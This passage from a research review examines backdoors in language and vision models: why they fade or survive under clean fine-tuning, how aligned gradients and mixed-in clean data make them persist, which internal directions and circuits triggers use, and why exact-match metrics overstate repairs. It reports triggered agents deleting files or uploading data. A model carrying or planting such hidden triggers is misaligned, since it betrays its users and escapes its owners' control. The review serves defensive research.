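The learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, although it would have taken only three times as many if the backdoor had decayed steadily in proportion to the learning rate. Both rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and the training noticeably reduced the models' other abilities.

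### Gradients measured in language models

Few researchers have measured clean and backdoor gradients in language models. Two papers do so, and both find that ordinary backdoors fade under clean fine-tuning.

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a backdoor that makes a model refuse to classify film reviews. They fine-tuned the models on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems, with some clean reviews mixed in. Each cell gives attack success in per cent at the start, after the clean reviews and after the other tasks:

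| Model | Rare-word trigger | Direct edit of the weights | Trigger with aligned gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 100, 70, 10 | 69, 48, 51 | 100, 100, 99 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 46, 0, 0 | 53, 54, 52 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 87, 4, 2 | 49, 53, 55 | 100, 100, 100 |

The cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20 for the rare-word trigger, an angle of 78 degrees, and 0.60 for the aligned trigger, an angle of 53 degrees. Zhang and colleagues attributed the survival of the patch backdoor in image classifiers to its angle of almost 79 degrees. The rare-word backdoor had nearly the same angle but faded, while the aligned backdoor lasted despite its smaller angle.

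This counts against the idea that perpendicular gradients protect a backdoor, but the comparison is limited because Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, not the weights, and reported cosines for only two triggers. They describe the cosine of 0.20 as a misalignment that makes clean training work against the backdoor. If the cosine between the weight gradients were positive, however, a small clean step would slightly strengthen the backdoor. Alignment can't be the only way to make a backdoor last, because the backdoors from direct edits kept most of their effect even though no one chose their triggers for alignment.

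Their theory gives a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos(angle)

where Δ limits how far the weights move, G limits the length of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. They conclude that perfectly aligned gradients keep the backdoor loss from rising. The bound supports this only if Δ is at most 2υG/β, since for larger movements the squared term outweighs the last one.

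A further experiment gives better support for the link with the clean task. When the second round left out the clean reviews, the 1.5-billion-weight model had 67% attack success for the aligned trigger and 81% accuracy on reviews, compared with 100% and 88% when the reviews were included. Training on the clean task apparently helped maintain the backdoor, as expected if the two share a gradient direction.

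Zhan and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the weights in their software agents, using

C = g_b · g_c / ‖g_b‖

which is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. A negative C means that a small clean step raises the backdoor loss. C was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, whose attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. The gradients were thus slightly opposed, and the model with the least opposition kept the most of its backdoor.

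The starting gradients alone can't explain such large drops. The backdoor loss was below 0.0001 in all three models, so its gradient was probably tiny. Even if that gradient had length 1 and neither gradient changed, 3,000 plain gradient steps at the learning rate used would raise the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor loss by only about 0.012. Curvature, or gradients that changed during training, must have caused most of the drops.

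They also built versions of the 7-billion-weight model in which C stayed between −0.009 and 0.008 while the starting backdoor loss varied. After fine-tuning, attack success ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. A C near zero means that the gradients are nearly perpendicular or the clean gradient is small, and it did not determine whether the backdoor survived in either case. When they held the starting loss roughly constant, backdoors with a higher C generally survived better, though not at every step. They could only approximately separate the effect of C from that of the starting loss.

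In the same study, alignment helped less than Cui and colleagues had found. After Zhan and colleagues adapted the aligned trigger to their agents, 52% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger. (These figures come from an earlier division of the data in which some examples overlapped.)

Two other results fit older explanations. In two versions of the model, the backdoor also fired on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and both versions lost it completely within the first pass through the clean data. This fits the central idea of 2018, that clean training can easily correct a backdoor that clean inputs activate. The researchers also continued fine-tuning an ordinary backdoored model that still had 17% attack success. Attack success fell to 16% after 800 steps on the original data and to 2% after 3,100 steps on new data. The new data probably gave the model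 more errors to correct, but the comparison is uneven because the numbers of steps differed.

### Directions and circuits behind a trigger

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied how triggers act inside transformers, using 33 image models in which attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. For each layer, they calculated a backdoor direction r from the average difference between triggered and clean images, much as Abad and colleagues did.

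Adding r to the vectors of clean images in one well-chosen layer made the models give the attacker's label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8% of them. They then scaled r to length 1 and removed it from every matrix that writes to the token vectors:

W_new = W − rrᵀW

Multiplying by rᵀ gives rᵀW_new = 0, so the outputs of these matrices no longer have a component along r. Average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The method clearly failed only on CIFAR-100 when the trigger was an overlaid image.

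The trigger's path through the layers depended on its type. With fixed patterns, such as a patch or an overlaid image, the direction already worked in the earliest layers if the researchers changed all the tokens. The single token that the model uses for its final prediction picked up the trigger later, usually over two or three layers. With subtle triggers, such as slight warping, that token picked up the trigger earlier, perhaps because each square of the image contains enough evidence of the trigger by itself.

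These results fit an explanation based on directions better than one based on neurons, since a direction in a transformer need not match any single neuron. Classification of clean images also barely depends on the direction. But clean images may vary along it, and Karayalçin and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, so the experiments don't show whether clean training would leave it unchanged.

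In language models, a trigger can work partly through components that the model regularly uses on clean text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after three particular Latin words. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time to find the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, then did the same for ordinary French and German text. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, compared with almost none expected by chance.

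The trigger's signal formed early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The backdoor thus seems to have its own mechanism for detecting the trigger but to reuse the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language. Clean text produces gradients for the attention heads in the reused mechanism, but predicting clean text also depends on those heads, so fine-tuning should tend to preserve that half of the backdoor.

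Other backdoors may rely less on features the model already has. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a 2026 benchmark that includes backdoors which stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In four of six models, planting one hardly changed the strength of the model's own internal direction for refusal, and they found no clear relation between the backdoor and that strength. Strength is only one property of a direction, so the backdoors could still use it in other ways. After the poisoning, many words other than the trigger also stopped the models from refusing.

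*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) separated detecting a trigger from acting on it. The agents, built on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, wrote a recognisable phrase when they noticed the trigger and then took a harmful action, such as deleting a file. To remove this unknown backdoor, the researchers planted a second one with a known trigger and then trained that one away. In 35 of 40 cases, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5%.

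Some models learned to refuse the second backdoor's action but still announced its trigger every time. One repaired model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor still appeared among the likely outputs of its middle layers. This resembles the earlier repair that disconnects a backdoor without erasing it. However, the method isn't clean fine-tuning, because it trains on triggers other than the original one.

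### Clean data that create a backdoor

Clean examples can also help a language model learn a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues, who found that plain digits strengthened a patch backdoor in the digit classifier, saw a larger effect in some of their experiments with language models. In one, they told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German words, and the copy never answered in German.

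When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and none of those that didn't. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

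Two other experiments used text in which the poisoned answers were visible:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poisoned only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names, for Michael | Bird names still in use, for other users | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading test, after a prompt asking for this | Normal answers, after a standard prompt | Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

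The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero, as did removing the names from all the examples.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression on two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Let w_task and w_trig be their weights, and n_p and n_c the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. If the clean tasks match the poisoned ones exactly, training minimises

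n_p(w_task + w_trig − 1)² + n_c w_task² + a w_task² + c w_trig²

The last two terms keep the model close to its starting point. They assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much larger part of the input than a name. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

w_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, w_trig rises from 0.03 without clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. As with the digits, the clean examples are evidence that the trigger accounts for the behaviour.

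The same regression shows why the order of training matters. If the model first learns from the poisoned examples alone and an owner later fine-tunes it on clean ones, the clean examples push w_task to zero. They don't contain the trigger, so w_trig gets no gradient and stays at 0.03, which means the later clean data don't create the backdoor. If the model first learns from a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, w_trig stays at 0.76 for the same reason, and the backdoor survives. This is the simplest form of the explanation based on unused directions.

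Results from real models are less consistent. In Gemma, a smaller model, the German backdoor appeared under LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64 and under full fine-tuning, but in most full fine-tuning runs it disappeared in later passes through the same mixture. The backdoor never appeared when LoRA training used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The regression leaves out the optimiser, and most of the derivations for image classifiers assume plain gradient descent, which language-model training rarely uses.

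### When attack success misdescribes a repair

A classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't, but a language model can express the same behaviour in many ways. Suppose a trigger makes a model reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." If the repaired model replies "We are sorry. We cannot help with that," an exact-match test would miss the backdoor, even though the user still gets no answer. A model that responds to the trigger with nonsense would also pass.

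Huang and colleagues found a more dangerous version in their agents. After they planted a second backdoor, the original trigger sometimes set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. Attack success for the original action had fallen, but the trigger still controlled the model. Zhan and colleagues likewise count only one exact upload command as a success, so their survival figures could miss other harmful responses.

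Studies that count only how often a model produces the attacker's exact output can overstate how much of a backdoor clean training removes. The rates at which ordinary backdoors reportedly fade in language models are therefore upper limits on how often the models return to normal. A better test would compare the repaired model's answers to the same questions with and without the trigger, and check whether both are useful.
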